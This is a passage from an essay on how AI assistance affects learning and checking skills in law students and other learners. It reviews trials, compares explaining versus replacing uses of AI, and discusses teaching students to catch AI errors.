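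The trials in which weaker law students gained the most from AI measured the quality of the finished work, which can improve while the student's own judgment does not. Weak drafts improved in Minnesota, and in the 2024 trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, the least skilled students' work improved the most.

In a hypothetical example, a weak student working alone gets 50% of the points in a memo right, and a strong student gets 85%. Both then use a tool that is right on 90% of them. The weak student accepts everything and gets 90% right. The strong student accepts the correct points, corrects half of the errors and gets 95%. The gap between their memos has shrunk from 35 points to 5, but the weak student has caught none of the tool's errors.

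A supervisor who sees only the two memos will have trouble telling which student needs help. Cline writes of the 2024 trial that "AI made weak performers look adequate." As a result, a law firm could put someone in charge of checking a brief before they are able to do it.

### Explaining, replacing or revising

The way people used AI accounts for many of the differences between these results.

| Study | What the AI did | Result |
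|---|---|---|
| Bednar and colleagues, first memo | Summarized sources that students also read | Same quiz scores, better later memo |
| Shen and Tamkin, top three rows | Explained concepts or code | About the same quiz scores as without AI |
| Shen and Tamkin, bottom three rows | Wrote or repaired the code | Much lower quiz scores |
| Shostak and colleagues | Replaced the opinion with a summary | Worse answers |
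| Bednar and colleagues, last task | Revised a finished memo | Weak drafts often better, some strong ones worse |

People did as well as or better than the comparison group when they used AI to understand material that they also worked through themselves. They did worse when AI did the work for them or replaced the material. The three endoscopy studies do not fit this pattern, because the AI did the same job in each, yet one found a loss, one found no lasting change and one found a possible benefit.

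Other experiments had similar results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial in which 211 people took a test without AI. Those who were given access to an assistant beforehand scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than those who were not. The gains were greatest among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while people who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI initially improved performance but then reduced people's performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations. Most of that loss was among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

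The comparisons between users in all these experiments have the same weakness. The researchers randomly assigned access to AI, but the participants chose whether to ask for explanations or answers. Someone who asks for an explanation probably wants to learn and might have done well with any tool. The Minnesota trial avoids this problem for the first memo, because the researchers told the whole AI group how to use Gemini. But they did not tell another group to use it badly, so the trial cannot show that the instructions made the difference.

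Averaging many studies does not settle the question either. Mahmoud describes a 2026 analysis of AI's effects on learning in science and technology subjects that first found a positive overall effect. That effect disappeared after the researchers adjusted for journals' tendency to publish favorable results, and results varied so much between studies that the average would be a poor guide to any one course.

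### Teaching people to check

Law students seem to know more about the penalties for fake citations than about how to avoid submitting them. Of the Indian law students surveyed for *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, 81.6% knew that submitting invented cases could lead to contempt proceedings, but 71.1% had no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

One way to train students is to have them practice on errors. Mahmoud recommends repeatedly showing them a mix of correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong AI output, along with some that is correct for the wrong reason. A law teacher could plant a misquotation, an overstated holding and an outdated case in an otherwise correct memo, so that students cannot succeed by rejecting everything, and then show them what they missed.

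Experiments with planted errors, such as those with the radiologists and the teachers who graded videos, measured how well people check but did not test whether they improve with practice. The closest evidence comes from the experiment in which people stopped listening to an always-wrong chatbot once they saw the correct answers. They learned to distrust that chatbot, which is easier than finding one bad citation among twenty good ones.

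Another method is to research a question before consulting AI. Midpage's *VAILL's AI Augmented Legal Research Class Write-Up* describes a class in which students spent a weekend researching a problem by traditional methods, then repeated the research with any AI tools they liked. According to the write-up, knowing the issue made the AI's answers easier to check. That seems plausible, but Midpage sells legal research software and the class had no comparison group. The Minnesota trial is also slight evidence against making this a general rule, since students who started with AI learned no less than those who started without it. But in that trial Gemini worked from 12 pages of sources. Independent research should be more useful when the AI has to find the cases itself, because it may invent or miss some.

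After students hand in their work, teachers can also test how well they understand it. Mahmoud suggests asking them to explain it aloud or adapt it to changed requirements. For a legal memo, a teacher might change one fact and ask whether the cited case still applies. This would expose the weak student in the invented example, whose memo looks nearly as good as the strong student's. Mahmoud suggests these tests as a way to measure learning, and nobody seems to have tested whether they also make people better at catching AI errors.

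The University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Nicholas Bednar ’16, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen, and Daniel Schwarcz Co-Author* (2026) quotes advice from Bednar and colleagues. They recommend using AI mainly for work that one can assess independently, giving it narrow parts of a project, and not relying on it when tired or under severe time pressure. These rules are sensible, but the trial did not compare students who followed them with students who did not. The first rule is also harder for beginners to follow than for experienced lawyers, because beginners often cannot yet assess the work.

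For that reason, Schwarcz still bans AI for first-year students. He told the American Arbitration Association that these students need to develop the basic skills themselves, but that there are no data on how AI affects those skills over the long term. A ban may also be hard to enforce. In the first pilot for the programming experiment, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter instructions. Schwarcz's first-year students take closed-book exams without access to AI.
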